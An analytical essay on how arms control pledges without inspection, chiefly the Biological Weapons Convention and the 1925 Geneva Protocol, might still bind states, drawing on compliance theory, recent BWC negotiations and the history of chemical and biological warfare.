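# How unverifiable arms control pledges constrain states

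## Arms control pledges without inspection, and the Biological Weapons Convention

An arms control pledge is a government's promise to limit a weapon or give it up. The best-known pledges come with verification, meaning agreed procedures, such as inspections, for checking whether a state keeps its promise. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency account for uranium and plutonium in civilian plants, and inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 visit chemical factories. But governments have also promised to give up weapons without verification. The largest pledge of that kind is the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which bans germs and toxins as weapons but has no inspectors. It opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975.

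Governments continue to make arms control pledges that nobody can verify. Some have dismantled arsenals under such pledges, while the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and went on building the weapons. The pledges are puzzling because, if a weapon is useful and nobody can tell whether a government has it, a government that cares only about its own security seems to have little reason to keep its word. Its rivals can work this out too, so they have little reason to believe it. By this reasoning, the pledges are worthless and governments shouldn't bother making them.

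An unverified pledge has no agreed means of checking compliance. In 1991, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to withdraw thousands of short-range nuclear weapons but arranged no inspections, although inspectors could have counted warheads at the depots. A pledge is unverifiable only if nobody knows of a workable way to check it. A government's promise not to ask an AI model for help in designing a pathogen is close to unverifiable if the government runs the model on its own closed computers.

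An arms control pledge can lack inspectors whether or not it is legally binding. The BWC has no inspectors, but it is a treaty and binds its members under international law. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement also has no inspectors, and it is only politically binding, meaning that it is a public commitment that creates no legal duty.

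### What the convention requires

Nearly every state belongs to the BWC. *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, counts 189 members and four states that have signed without ratifying. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Biological weapons and health security threats* puts membership at 190 after Comoros and Kiribati joined in 2025, but 189 is the better figure. *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025), by Richard Guthrie, who reports daily from BWC meetings under the name CBW Events, lists those two states as the 188th and 189th members. *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, also gives 189.

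In Article I, the core promise, members agree never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no protective or other peaceful justification. The ban also covers equipment to deliver them as weapons. It depends on purpose rather than on a list of forbidden germs, so a laboratory may hold anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine but may not grow them to fill a bomb. Specialists call this the general purpose criterion. It covers much more than finished weapons and, as CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) explains, includes pathogens that nobody has discovered yet. Article I does not name research, which the negotiators deleted from an earlier draft, or use, which the Geneva Protocol of 1925 already prohibited.

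Article II of the convention obliges members to destroy existing stocks or turn them to peaceful purposes, and Article III forbids them to help anyone else acquire biological weapons. Article IV requires each state to prohibit and prevent the banned activities on its own territory, typically by passing laws that apply the ban to people and laboratories.

A member that suspects another of cheating has two routes under the treaty (United Nations, 2025). Article V provides for consultation, either between the states concerned or among all the members. Article VI allows a complaint to the UN Security Council, which may investigate, and members must cooperate with any investigation. The second route is weak because five of the states that might face a complaint hold a veto in the Council. Russia tried both routes in 2022 with accusations about American-supported laboratories in Ukraine. The consultation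 settled nothing, and the Council voted three to two against Russia's request for an inquiry, with ten abstentions.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no provision for routine inspections and no organisation to carry them out. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, describes the result as "a gentleman's agreement with diplomatic trappings".

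The convention's members have tried to make up for some of the lack of inspection by sharing information. In 1986 they agreed on confidence-building measures, under which states submit annual declarations on matters such as high-containment laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. In 1991 they added biodefence work and past weapons programmes. Nobody checks the declarations, so a state with a secret programme can leave it out, but they still have some value as evidence. Revill (2023), in *Verifying the BWC*, adapts a list of warning signs from a 2013 British paper. The list includes a persistent failure to submit full declarations, along with covert purchases of equipment and secretive laboratories that publish nothing. Revill adds that hardly any of these signs would be conclusive alone.

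### Why checking is hard

Almost everything a biological weapons programme needs also has a peaceful use. A fermenter that grows bacteria for a vaccine can grow them for a weapon, and the same microbiologists could run it for either purpose. Biodefence, which is research and equipment meant to protect against biological attack, resembles weapons work even more closely. Testing whether a mask or a vaccine works against airborne anthrax requires anthrax, and may require turning it into an aerosol. An inspector who saw that experiment would see much of what a weapons laboratory would contain. Revill recalls the Dutch delegation's remark in 1992 that nobody should expect to find a notice board at the gate announcing a centre for biological weapons, and the staff inside would not reveal its purpose either.

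The Biological Weapons Convention is hard to verify partly because of the materials involved, not only because it bans by purpose. The Chemical Weapons Convention also bans by purpose, yet it has inspectors. A militarily useful chemical arsenal takes tonnes of ingredients, and inspectors can track many of them through factories and customs posts. Nuclear weapons need uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can weigh. But a state can grow a stock of bacteria from a small vial whenever it wants one, so an inventory is a poor guide to what the state will hold a few days later. Staff can also kill the culture and sterilise the vessel before inspectors arrive. Modern forensic methods may still find genetic traces, but traces of anthrax don't prove a violation if the laboratory openly makes anthrax vaccine.

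The number of possible sites also makes inspection difficult. Revill cites a 2023 survey that found 51 laboratories working at the highest level of biological containment, with 18 more planned or under construction. About half of these laboratories were smaller than a tennis court. At least 57 enhanced laboratories operated one level down, and there were many more ordinary facilities below those. A weapons programme could operate outside the most secure laboratories, so inspectors could not watch only those.

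Fluegel reports that some BWC experts increasingly doubt whether true verification is possible. Revill is more hopeful, and bases his case on a study by government experts in the early 1990s, known as VEREX. The group examined 21 possible measures, from reading scientific publications to interviewing staff on site. It concluded that certain measures could strengthen the convention in combination, even though individual measures had serious shortcomings. Since then, commercial satellite images have become much sharper and open-source investigation has developed as a method.

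This disagreement is partly about what verification must achieve, and the BWC's members have never agreed on a definition. If verification means proof that no weapons programme exists, the sceptics are surely right that the BWC cannot be verified. Revill asks only for a regime that gives more assurance about honest states, investigates suspicions promptly and makes cheating harder and riskier. He accepts that the evidence will often fall far short of proof beyond reasonable doubt and that governments will have to make a political judgement. By that lower standard the BWC is unverified, but nobody has shown whether it could be verified, because no inspectorate has ever tried.

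### The protocol that failed in 2001

The convention nearly gained an inspection system. After VEREX, its members set up a negotiating body, the Ad Hoc Group, which spent the second half of the 1990s drafting a legally binding protocol. States would have declared relevant facilities, received visits and faced investigations when others suspected a violation. By Revill's account, the planners envisaged an organisation of around 250 people that would make about 100 visits and inspections a year, at an annual cost of $30 million ($53 million in 2023 prices).

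In July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States would not support the draft protocol. Washington argued that it would do little to detect or deter cheating, and would put national security and companies' confidential information at risk. Inspections could miss cheating and still expose secrets because visits would go mostly to declared sites. Biodefence laboratories and drug companies that declared themselves honestly would bear the intrusion, while a hidden programme stayed off the list. The United States also had many such laboratories and companies to protect.

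That argument is a reason not to expect too much of routine visits. It applies less to investigations of suspected sites, which were the part meant for hidden programmes. Disagreement over investigations extended beyond the United States. Revill notes that the negotiators broadly agreed on the need for some power to investigate but fought long and bitterly over the rules. Several of these disputes were unresolved when the talks collapsed, so it is far from certain that American support would have produced a working protocol.

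The Ad Hoc Group never met its goal, and the convention's members did not formally discuss verification for two decades afterwards. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) includes a line preserving the Ad Hoc Group's mandate. The convention's permanent staff, the Implementation Support Unit, consisted of four people in 2023, and the budget for the unit and that year's meetings was about $2.1 million. The organisation that enforces the chemical weapons ban spent $32.4 million in the same year on verification and inspections alone.

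### The Working Group and the American offer

The deadlock eased in December 2022, when a conference of the members set up the Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention. Its mandate covers seven topics, including compliance and verification. The group decides by consensus, so any one state can block a decision. The members hoped it would finish by the end of 2025, but it did not.

In September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the BWC "by pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Russia called the idea brilliant. Fluegel regards the speech as a notable change of tone from a country that for decades had responded tepidly to proposals for binding verification, but he also reports that no BWC expert expects AI to close the gap alone. Software can search publications, purchases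 and satellite images faster than human analysts, which would help in deciding where to look. But it cannot get inspectors into a closed laboratory, and it gives no special insight into the intentions of the people inside.

By early December 2025 Fluegel was complaining of a lack of further action. This was slightly too harsh, since SIPRI records that American diplomats used the General Assembly's disarmament committee that year to invite other countries into a US-led AI verification initiative. In August 2026 the United States and Germany held an event in Geneva on AI tools for the convention. The event's description in UNODA's programme is more modest than the speech. It focuses on near-term practical applications and leaves larger possibilities for when the models are more mature and the necessary data more available.

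The United States has been cautious in the negotiations themselves. The members agree that their next five-yearly Review Conference, due in 2027, should create a new open-ended group on compliance and verification. In February 2026 the American delegation proposed confining that group to Articles I and II, as CBW Events reports, and many others objected. Some wanted the group to consider the treaty's other prohibitions as well, and some wanted it to cover Article X, on peaceful cooperation. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that the Americans raised questions in August about the phrase "legally-binding". None of this contradicts Trump's offer outright, and a narrow agenda may be more practical. But a verification system that everyone can trust would need everyone's consent to its rules, and the delegations have been unable to settle those rules since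 the 1990s.

A Dutch diplomat found a compromise on scope that August. According to the United Nations transcript, he said the new group could discuss prohibited activities, agents and toxins including their quantities, and equipment and means of delivery, following the wording of Article I. The delegations accepted nearly all of this. They also agreed on the passage about confidence-building measures, after arguing over how to balance changes to the declarations against other, voluntary steps. By the end of August they had provisionally approved 93.5 per cent of the draft report, according to the secretariat's count reported in CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026).

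The percentage overstates progress, because every paragraph is conditional on agreement to the whole and the hardest disputes, such as the one over trade sanctions and export controls, remain unresolved. Iran and Russia have both raised objections in recent sessions. It also takes little to stop the members from acting. According to the BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025), their annual meeting that December failed to agree on its programme of work or rules of procedure and ended on the first of its three scheduled days. CBW Events noted that none of the dozen or so delegations that spoke explicitly backed Russia's position.

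The Working Group's last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026. If the session succeeds, the 2027 conference would receive a plan for two new bodies, one to review science and technology and one to promote peaceful cooperation, and the proposal for further talks on verification, but there would still be no inspectors. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement the process "risks imploding". Some delegates have begun to wonder privately whether the century-old Geneva Protocol might offer a better forum.

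## Four ways an unverified pledge could bind a state

A government that keeps an arms control pledge without inspections must have some other reason to comply. According to Antonia Chayes (2006) in *Security in an Age of Anxiety*, verification is meant to deter would-be violators and reassure states that comply. Scholars have proposed four things that might partly serve these purposes without verification: legal commitment, guidance to the organisations that could build the weapon, reputation, and norms. These overlap, and a state that never builds the weapon may be responding to all of them or to none. Testing each one therefore requires a prediction that the history of a real pledge could contradict.

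### Law, and orders inside the government

Officials don't like deciding the same question twice, and *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes 1993) rests part of its case for treaties on this reluctance. Policy analysis takes money and the attention of senior people, so a government that has decided against a weapon follows that rule and won't reconsider it every year unless something important has changed. Officials who dislike a treaty mostly argue about what its words mean, because anyone who recommends breaking it outright "bears a heavy burden of persuasion".

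Legal commitment therefore works by settling a question. It may also make a breach more damaging to a state's foreign relations. Chayes and Chayes give the example of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited American and Soviet missile defences. They argue that a new Soviet defensive system would have drawn some limited American response without the treaty, but that building the same system in breach of it would have damaged relations in all areas for a long time.

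If this theory is right, then once a treaty takes effect, officials should argue less about whether to have the weapon and more about what the treaty permits. Records of ministers reconsidering the weapon on its military merits, with nobody raising the treaty as an obstacle, would count against the theory. So would a political pledge with no legal force that held just as well in similar circumstances, since the legal form would then have added nothing. Wunderlich, Müller and Jakob (2021), in *WMD Compliance and Enforcement in a Changing Global Context*, come close to the view that legal form adds nothing. They call legally binding agreements indispensable, but conclude that success depends on "wilful agency", meaning committed governments, and not on the type of agreement.

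The guidance channel works when a pledge becomes orders, budgets and reviews in the places that could build the weapon. A foreign ministry can treat a treaty as settled law while the weapons laboratories carry on as before. Abram Chayes described this channel in "An Inquiry into the Workings of Arms Control Agreements", a 1972 article in the *Harvard Law Review*. He objected to the common picture of the state as a single person who is always calculating whether to cheat. A large weapons programme needs many agencies over many years. By the time a treaty takes effect, those agencies have usually fought over its terms and accepted a compromise, and their plans and budgets start to assume that the state will comply. A proposal to cheat then has to get past many people with reasons to block it.

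According to the later article, American preparation for arms control talks normally involved the National Security Council staff, the State and Defense departments, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the CIA and a separate disarmament agency. The officials who negotiate an agreement often go on to run it, and they may take a breach personally. Chayes and Chayes cite the early meetings of the world trade agreement, which resembled a reunion of the people who had drafted it and who would have been embarrassed to break their own rules.

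All this fits the United States better than the Soviet Union. Chayes and Chayes suggest in a footnote that the Soviet process was not fundamentally different, apart from its more compartmentalised bureaucracy. But that difference matters a lot, because if only a few people know that a programme exists, the lawyers and budget officers who might object never see the proposal.

Evidence that a pledge worked through guidance includes orders to close production lines, smaller budgets, reviews of doubtful projects and new work for the staff. If a government announces a pledge but its laboratories receive no new instructions, the pledge did not work through guidance, even if the state never builds the weapon. Guidance doesn't require a treaty. A president can issue the orders based on his own announcement, although his successor can withdraw them just as easily.

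### Reputation

The legal scholar Andrew Guzman set out an influential theory of reputation in *A Compliance-Based Theory of International Law* (2002). A government that has kept its past promises can get more in exchange for the next one, because its partners expect it to deliver. A government known to cheat has to offer more, accept inspections or go without a deal. Guzman assumes that governments are selfish, so they will keep an inconvenient promise if the future bargains they would lose are worth more than what they would gain by breaking it. On this theory, a treaty puts more reputation at stake than an informal declaration does. But Guzman expected reputation to matter least where the stakes are highest, and he counted arms agreements among those areas.

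George Downs and Michael Jones weakened the theory further in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, also from 2002, by arguing that a state has several reputations. When a state breaks an agreement, other governments mainly lose trust in its commitments under agreements it would face similar pressures to break. A country that cheats on fishing quotas may still be a good military ally. By the same logic, a government caught with a secret germ laboratory would struggle to win trust for its next weapons pledge but could still sign trade deals.

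Nobody can punish a breach they don't know about, and knowing may not be enough. In his 1961 essay "After Detection – What?", the strategist Fred Iklé, who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, urged governments to study what an opponent "may do to escape the penalty of being detected" (quoted by Brad Roberts in the *Nonproliferation Review*). With biological weapons, the opponent can deny everything. Guy Roberts (2003), in *Arms Control without Arms Control*, calls it virtually impossible to prove a violation of the BWC without a weapon or compelling evidence of intent. Accusers also make mistakes. Antonia Chayes warns that evidence about dual-use technology can mislead in either direction, and mentions the Sudanese pharmaceutical plant that the United States bombed under Clinton.

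If reputation restrains governments, they should behave better when they expect violations to be exposed, and exposed violators should get worse terms in later negotiations. If a violator got its next arms agreement on the same terms as before, that would be hard to reconcile with Guzman's argument. Evidence that other states trusted a violator less on weapons but traded with it as before would support Downs and Jones.

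### Norms and taboos

A norm affects what leaders think they may do, sometimes before they consider the consequences. Richard Price, in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), argued that the cruelty of gas cannot by itself explain why governments singled it out, since other weapons also kill horribly. The prohibition had a political history, in which governments came to associate respect for it with being civilised. Nina Tannenwald, in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), asked why the United States had not used nuclear weapons since 1945, even against enemies that had none. Fear of retaliation is a poor explanation for those cases. She argued that moral revulsion was part of the reason, at first because leaders had to weigh the political damage of using the weapons, and later because they came closer to taking non-use for granted.

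Price and Tannenwald were mainly explaining why states refrain from using weapons, but the BWC concerns possession, which, unlike use, is easy to hide. A taboo on using weapons doesn't automatically extend to making or possessing them. A scientist could find it unthinkable to spread plague and still think it prudent to grow some in case the enemy does.

In its strong form, the theory predicts that leaders will not discuss the weapon as an ordinary option, and that they will hold back even when it would be useful and nobody would find out. Minutes showing that leaders discussed the weapon purely in terms of range and cost would refute the theory, at least for the people in the room. Public statements are much weaker evidence, because a government that cheats has every reason to deny it, whether or not its leaders feel any revulsion. Guy Roberts, who thought inspections under the BWC futile,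 still judged the norm strong because no country admits to having biological weapons, but such denials show only that governments expect condemnation.

### Signing what costs nothing

The four channels matter only if pledges change behaviour, and in the 1990s scholars disagreed about whether treaties of any kind do. Optimists often quoted the lawyer Louis Henkin, who wrote that "almost all nations observe almost all principles of international law". Chayes and Chayes admitted that nobody had proved this or could. It is unclear, for example, how to weigh Iraq's unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. Chayes and Chayes adopted a general tendency to comply as a working assumption because it drew attention to ways of improving compliance other than punishment. They thought many breaches were not calculated cheating.

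Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that compliance was high but argued that this was weak evidence of cooperation. They imagine a school board member who thinks that music lessons waste money. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75 per cent, and the same number in a district that has cut nothing. Both orchestras make few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless, but her own orchestra may have switched from Mahler to Haydn, whose music is easier to play.

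States choose which treaties to sign. If they sign only those that require what they would have done anyway, their good compliance record is no evidence of the treaties' influence, a problem known as the selection effect. Downs and colleagues propose to correct for it by measuring a treaty's depth, which is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Researchers can roughly estimate what states would have done from the situation when they signed or from the trend in the years before.

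They considered most Cold War arms control shallow. SALT II, the American–Soviet treaty of 1979, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s required much more, and its members cheated. Japan broke the limits systematically and often in secret, and the United States failed to detect most of the violations. Two American aircraft carriers were also about 3,000 tons over the limit.

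Downs and colleagues use a simple model of trade to explain why deeper agreements need more enforcement. Two states start with tariffs of 100 per cent. If they agree to cut them by 5 per cent, the threat of returning to high tariffs for two periods is enough to prevent cheating. But even a threat never to cooperate again cannot sustain a cut of much more than 37 per cent, because the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefits of the deal. The violator must lose at least as much from the punishment as it gains from the violation, whether or not the punishment is fair.

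The treaties on intermediate-range missiles, conventional forces in Europe and strategic arms at the end of the Cold War are difficult for this argument to explain, because they required deep cuts but had no provisions for punishment. Downs and colleagues reply that the political system that would have kept the Soviet weapons no longer exists, so the cuts may have been less of a sacrifice than they appear. All three treaties also had inspections, so they provide little evidence that unverified pledges bind states. Downs and colleagues also concede that new technology, prices, ideas and domestic change have done more for international cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined.

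The debate over oil tankers bears more directly on verification. From 1954 to 1978, tankers regularly discharged far more oil at sea than the rules allowed. New rules then required separate ballast tanks, and compliance became almost perfect. The optimists counted this as a success for better rules and more openness. Downs and colleagues pointed to the power of ports to detain ships, since each day of detention cost the operator about $20,000. Both explanations depend on an inspector being able to see the tanks, and the BWC has no obvious equivalent.

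The selection effect is a serious problem for the claim that unverified pledges work, because a government that has lost interest in a weapon would happily sign a pledge against it. But explaining compliance by selection also requires evidence. Anyone can say that a state kept its pledge because it never wanted the weapon, and this cannot be refuted without independent evidence of what the state wanted. The most useful cases are those in which the government had a working programme when it made the pledge and officers still wanted to keep the programme.

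### Lulling the honest and covering the cheat

Selection would make unverified pledges useless but mostly harmless. Other critics think such pledges do damage. Brad Roberts describes opponents who consider arms control between military adversaries a "dangerous delusion". On this view, an honest state closes its programme, spends less on vaccines and detectors and tells its intelligence services to look elsewhere, while a cheating state keeps its weapon and can cite its membership when questioned. Under the BWC, the cheating state can also ask other members for equipment and training for peaceful purposes, and Guy Roberts complained that suspected proliferators were doing this.

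A state that cheats may never have signed in good faith. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) lists advantage, along with disarmament and stability, among the reasons states negotiate, and a ban that only the other side obeys is a considerable advantage. Some critics would abandon arms control altogether. A speaker in the National Institute for Public Policy's *Proceedings September 2025* (2025) compared arms control agreements to household clutter that owners should thank and throw out, because the agreements had not brought the expected stability and predictability. According to Chayes and Chayes, however, Pentagon officials repeatedly told Congress during the Cold War that treaties with the Soviet Union gave them the predictability they needed for planning.

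The lulling objection is hard to reconcile with the selection effect. If a pledge led the honest state to disarm, it changed that state's behaviour, so the state did not give up only what it no longer wanted. The sceptic's best case combines them by treating the two sides differently. A pledge is hard to break for a government with independent lawyers, a free press and a legislature that controls spending, but not for a secretive one, so it binds only the side that was less likely to cheat.

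That is a strong argument against relying on a pledge but a weaker one against making it, since the BWC does not forbid vaccines, detectors or spies. A government that knows there are no inspectors also has less excuse for feeling safe than one that trusts a weak inspectorate. When Guy Roberts warned of a "Maginot treaty", after the French fortifications that the German army went around in 1940, he was criticizing the proposed inspection protocol. The phrase is less apt for a treaty that was never presented as a way to detect violations. Still, budgets do follow perceptions of threat, and a finance ministry looking for savings may not distinguish carefully between making a pledge and relying on one.

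### Why states don't simply verify

In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) compared five security arrangements for lessons about AI and concluded that verification is essential. They write that the lack of it undermined the Biological Weapons Convention. Why, then, do governments sign pledges without it?

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that a state will accept limits on its weapons only if it can see that its rival is complying. But inspections that prove compliance may also show the rival where a state's forces are and how to attack them. A deal is possible if inspections can prove compliance without revealing enough to endanger the inspected state. Often they can't, so rivals keep arming even when both would prefer a limit.

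President Eisenhower's Open Skies proposal of 1955 is a good illustration, although it predates the theory by decades. It would have let American and Soviet aircraft photograph each other's territory and required the two governments to exchange complete plans of their military establishments. SIPRI's *The politics of verification*, a study from the 1980s, finds that American leaders sincerely feared a surprise attack and wanted reassurance, but also that the main weakness in American plans for a nuclear strike was a lack of good targeting data, which the flights would have supplied. The Soviet Union therefore had a military reason to refuse, as well as its love of secrecy. Americans did not always welcome the idea of Soviet visitors either. William Colby, a former head of the CIA, doubted that the aircraft maker Lockheed would want Soviet colonels in its secret workshops.

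Antonia Chayes observes that biological weapons require more intrusive inspection than the large weapons of the Cold War, and that this inspection provides far less reassurance. Governments tend to leave out inspection where it is dangerous or ineffective, so differences between the BWC and the well-inspected chemical weapons treaty partly reflect differences between the weapons themselves. For biological weapons, the practical choice has usually been between an unverified pledge and no pledge at all.

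### A model of the decision to cheat

A small model shows how these arguments fit together. Suppose that a government breaks its pledge when

G > L + (d × R) + N

G is what the government expects to gain from the weapon after paying for it. L is internal obstruction by lawyers, budget officers and reluctant scientists, and both legal commitment and guidance add to it. The chance of exposure is d, and R is the damage exposure would do to the state's reputation, so the expected damage is d × R. N is how much the leaders mind breaking the norm even if nobody finds out. A full taboo does not appear here, because the leaders would never make this calculation. The numbers below are invented, and G is 10 throughout.

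| Situation | L | d | R | N | Total cost | Does the government cheat? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 0.1 | 30 | 1 | 6 | Yes |
| Higher chance of exposure | 2 | 0.4 | 30 | 1 | 15 | No |
| Stronger internal obstruction | 7 | 0.1 | 30 | 1 | 11 | No |
| The leader orders the violation | 0 | 0.1 | 30 | 1 | 4 | Yes |

At the starting point the costs are 2 + 3 + 1 = 6, and the state gains by cheating. Inspectors would stop it if they raised the chance of exposure to 0.4, but increasing L from 2 to 7 would also stop it, without inspectors. This is the best case for an unverified pledge. In some governments, insiders may be a bigger obstacle to cheating than outsiders, whereas the puzzle about such pledges rests on the assumption that cheating is easy unless outsiders can catch it.

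The model can also account for the sceptics' objections. If G is zero or less, the government doesn't want the weapon and gives up nothing by signing, which is the selection effect. With total costs of 6, the pledge changes behaviour only for governments whose gain lies between 0 and 6. Lulling a rival can raise G. Suppose a government that would gain 5 from the weapon keeps its pledge, and its rival stops buying vaccines as a result. The weapon is then worth 8, which exceeds the costs, so the government cheats. False accusations also weaken deterrence, because d should strictly be the extra risk of accusation that cheating brings, and this is small if honest states are accused nearly as often as cheats.

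L is the least dependable term because it comes from subordinates' ability to refuse, delay or ask for the order in writing. When the leader himself orders the violation, he can dismiss objectors, exempt the programme from review and confine knowledge of it to people he trusts. L then drops to roughly zero, whether it started at 2 or at 7, and total costs fall to 4. Secrecy also lowers G somewhat, since an army can't train to use a weapon it doesn't know about. But with L at zero and the gain still at 10, the chance of exposure would have to be at least 0.3, three times its starting value, to prevent the violation. Without inspectors, that chance depends on foreign intelligence services and on whether someone inside the programme talks.

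## The Geneva Protocol and the taboo against biological weapons

Governments signed the Geneva Protocol on 17 June 1925, and it took effect in 1928. Its members promise not to use poison gas or "bacteriological methods of warfare" against one another, but the protocol does not ban possession, which is easier to hide than use. The text is barely a page long and provides for no inspections. The protocol had 146 members in April 2025 (Zanders, 2025, *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*).

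### A promise not to strike first

The Protocol left governments free to develop, make and store the weapons, because few officials thought a wider ban would work. In 1920 the military advisers of the League of Nations concluded that limits on production in peacetime would not prevent use in war, and that a ban on laboratory research was out of the question. The French delegate René Viviani argued that it would be even harder to stop the manufacture of gas than of guns and ammunition. Many of the chemicals had ordinary commercial uses, and the same problem later made germ laboratories hard to inspect. Zanders credits public opinion with keeping the subject under discussion when most of the officers and diplomats would have dropped it.

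The ban was also conditional. Members agreed to be bound only "as between themselves", so the Protocol did not bind a government fighting a non-member, a colony or a rebel army. Many governments added conditions through reservations. France declared in 1926 that the Protocol would cease to bind it towards any enemy whose forces, or whose allies' forces, broke the rules. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's guide *Geneva Protocol* concludes that such reservations turned the treaty into a no-first-use agreement. The Biological Weapons Convention is stricter, since its members renounce the weapons whatever anyone else does. Most members of the Protocol have since withdrawn their reservations to avoid contradicting the later treaties.

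A no-first-use agreement lets the victim of a violation retaliate with the same weapon, but this deters nobody if the victim has no such weapon.

### Ethiopia and China

Italy joined the Protocol in 1928 and Ethiopia in 1935, so the ban applied between them when Italy invaded that October. From December, Italian aircraft dropped mustard gas, which blisters the skin and lungs, on Ethiopian soldiers and civilians. Foreign Red Cross staff treated the victims and reported what they saw, and in June 1936 Emperor Haile Selassie described the attacks to the League in person. The League had already imposed trade sanctions over the invasion, but it left out oil and lifted the sanctions within weeks of his speech. Italy's defence ministry did not admit the gas attacks until 1996.

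Better verification would hardly have helped Ethiopia, because other governments knew at the time that Italy was using gas. Britain and France still hoped for Italian support against Germany and were unwilling to sacrifice much to punish Italy. In the earlier model's terms, the chance of exposure was close to one, but the damage from exposure was small.

Japan signed the Protocol in 1925 but did not ratify it until 1970, so it had no treaty obligation to obey the ban during its war with China. The Japanese army's Unit 731, led by the physician Shiro Ishii, killed thousands of prisoners in experiments and bred fleas infected with plague. Japanese aircraft dropped the fleas on the Chinese cities of Ningbo in 1940 and Changde in 1941. No other state is known to have spread disease among people on that scale. In *50 Years of the Biological Weapons Convention*, Lele (2025) calls Japan's attacks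 on China the only fully documented modern use of biological weapons by a state, which is slightly too strong because Lele also describes how German agents infected livestock with anthrax during the First World War.

Plague occurs naturally, and foreign governments were slow to believe the Chinese doctors who blamed Japan for outbreaks. A ban on using germs is therefore harder to verify than a ban on using gas. The penalty after the war was light. The Soviet Union tried twelve Japanese servicemen in 1949, but the United States gave Ishii and his colleagues immunity in exchange for their research results.

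Historians also report that Ishii used the Protocol to promote his programme, arguing that a weapon must be worth having if governments had gone to the trouble of banning it. If so, the pledge may have done harm as well as failing to restrain Japan. Nobody knows how much this argument mattered to his superiors, who had other reasons to want new weapons in China.

### Why armies in Europe held back

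Apart from a few small or disputed incidents, armies did not use gas on the battlefield in Europe between 1939 and 1945, although the main powers had large stocks. Moral revulsion can't explain Germany's decision not to use it in battle, because the same government was murdering millions of people with gas in its camps.

Fear of retaliation is the usual explanation for states' restraint. *Too brutal for war* (Allison, Herzog and Sukin, 2026) cites a 1949 account by Hermann Ochsner, a former general in Germany's chemical troops, for the claim that Hitler mainly feared Allied gas attacks on Germany. During the war, Germany had nerve agents far deadlier than anything in Allied stocks, but Hitler's advisers apparently told him that the Allies probably had them too. The use of gas against Ethiopia and China also fits this explanation, since neither could reply in kind. Japan used gas often in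 China but hardly at all against American forces, and President Franklin Roosevelt had publicly threatened to retaliate.

The explanation that fear of retaliation kept states from using chemical weapons in the Second World War has two weak points. By early 1945 Allied bombers had wrecked most large German cities and the regime was collapsing, so retaliation should have been less frightening, yet Germany still did not use its nerve agents. Governments also bombed cities even though they expected retaliation.

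A second possible explanation is that gas had little military value, though this explains restraint by attackers much better than restraint by defenders. Soldiers had masks by 1939, the wind could blow the gas back, and contaminated ground slowed an advancing army. The German army also depended on horses, which were hard to protect. But gas would sometimes have been very useful to a defender, especially against troops crowded on a beach. The American general Omar Bradley later wrote that even a light sprinkling of persistent gas on Omaha Beach might have cost the Allies their foothold in Normandy.

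The political scientist Jeffrey Legro offered another answer in *Cooperation under Fire* (1995). He compared gas with submarine attacks on merchant ships and the bombing of cities, which governments had also hoped to limit between the wars. Only the restraint on gas lasted. Legro attributed the difference to the beliefs and habits of the armed forces. Submarine attacks suited the German navy and bombing suited the Royal Air Force, but no comparably powerful service favoured gas. Officers who disliked gas neglected to prepare for it, and their leaders felt too unprepared to risk a gas war. Fear of retaliation therefore came partly from the officers' own dislike of gas.

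Legro's comparison is the best reason to doubt that deterrence was the whole explanation. However, an organisation's dislike of a weapon is difficult to separate from its judgement that the weapon is not much use. Richard Price thought that the stigma on gas had itself discouraged armies from making it a normal part of their plans. On that view, the Protocol had some of its effect years before the war, by influencing what officers chose to train for and buy.

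The Protocol's legal force seems to have mattered less. The United States did not ratify it until 1975, but Roosevelt promised in 1943 not to use gas first, so a non-member observed the same limit as the members. Britain was a member, yet in 1940 it planned to spray gas on German troops if they landed on its beaches, even if Germany had not used gas first. An army staff officer objected that Britain would lose the moral advantage of keeping its pledges, but Winston Churchill backed the plan. In July 1944 Churchill asked his military chiefs for a cold-blooded calculation of whether using gas would benefit Britain, and dismissed moral objections as absurd. The chiefs advised against it, largely because they doubted that it would be decisive and expected retaliation. A full taboo should have prevented such a discussion.

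The Protocol may still have helped by setting a simple limit. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that both sides can recognise "no gas" as a limit without negotiating, while "some gas" raises questions about how much and where. A simple limit can help even if neither side has moral objections to gas, as long as both can see when someone breaks it.

### Revulsion or fear of exposure

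The stigma on germ weapons is older than the treaties against them. Zanders writes in his chapter of Lele's book that American advisers at the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22 wanted to outlaw gas and classed it with "poisoning wells" and "introducing germs of disease". They apparently assumed that everyone already abhorred germ warfare. Three years later, at Poland's suggestion, governments added a ban on bacteriological warfare to the Geneva Protocol. They gave up little by doing so, since hardly any of them had such weapons.

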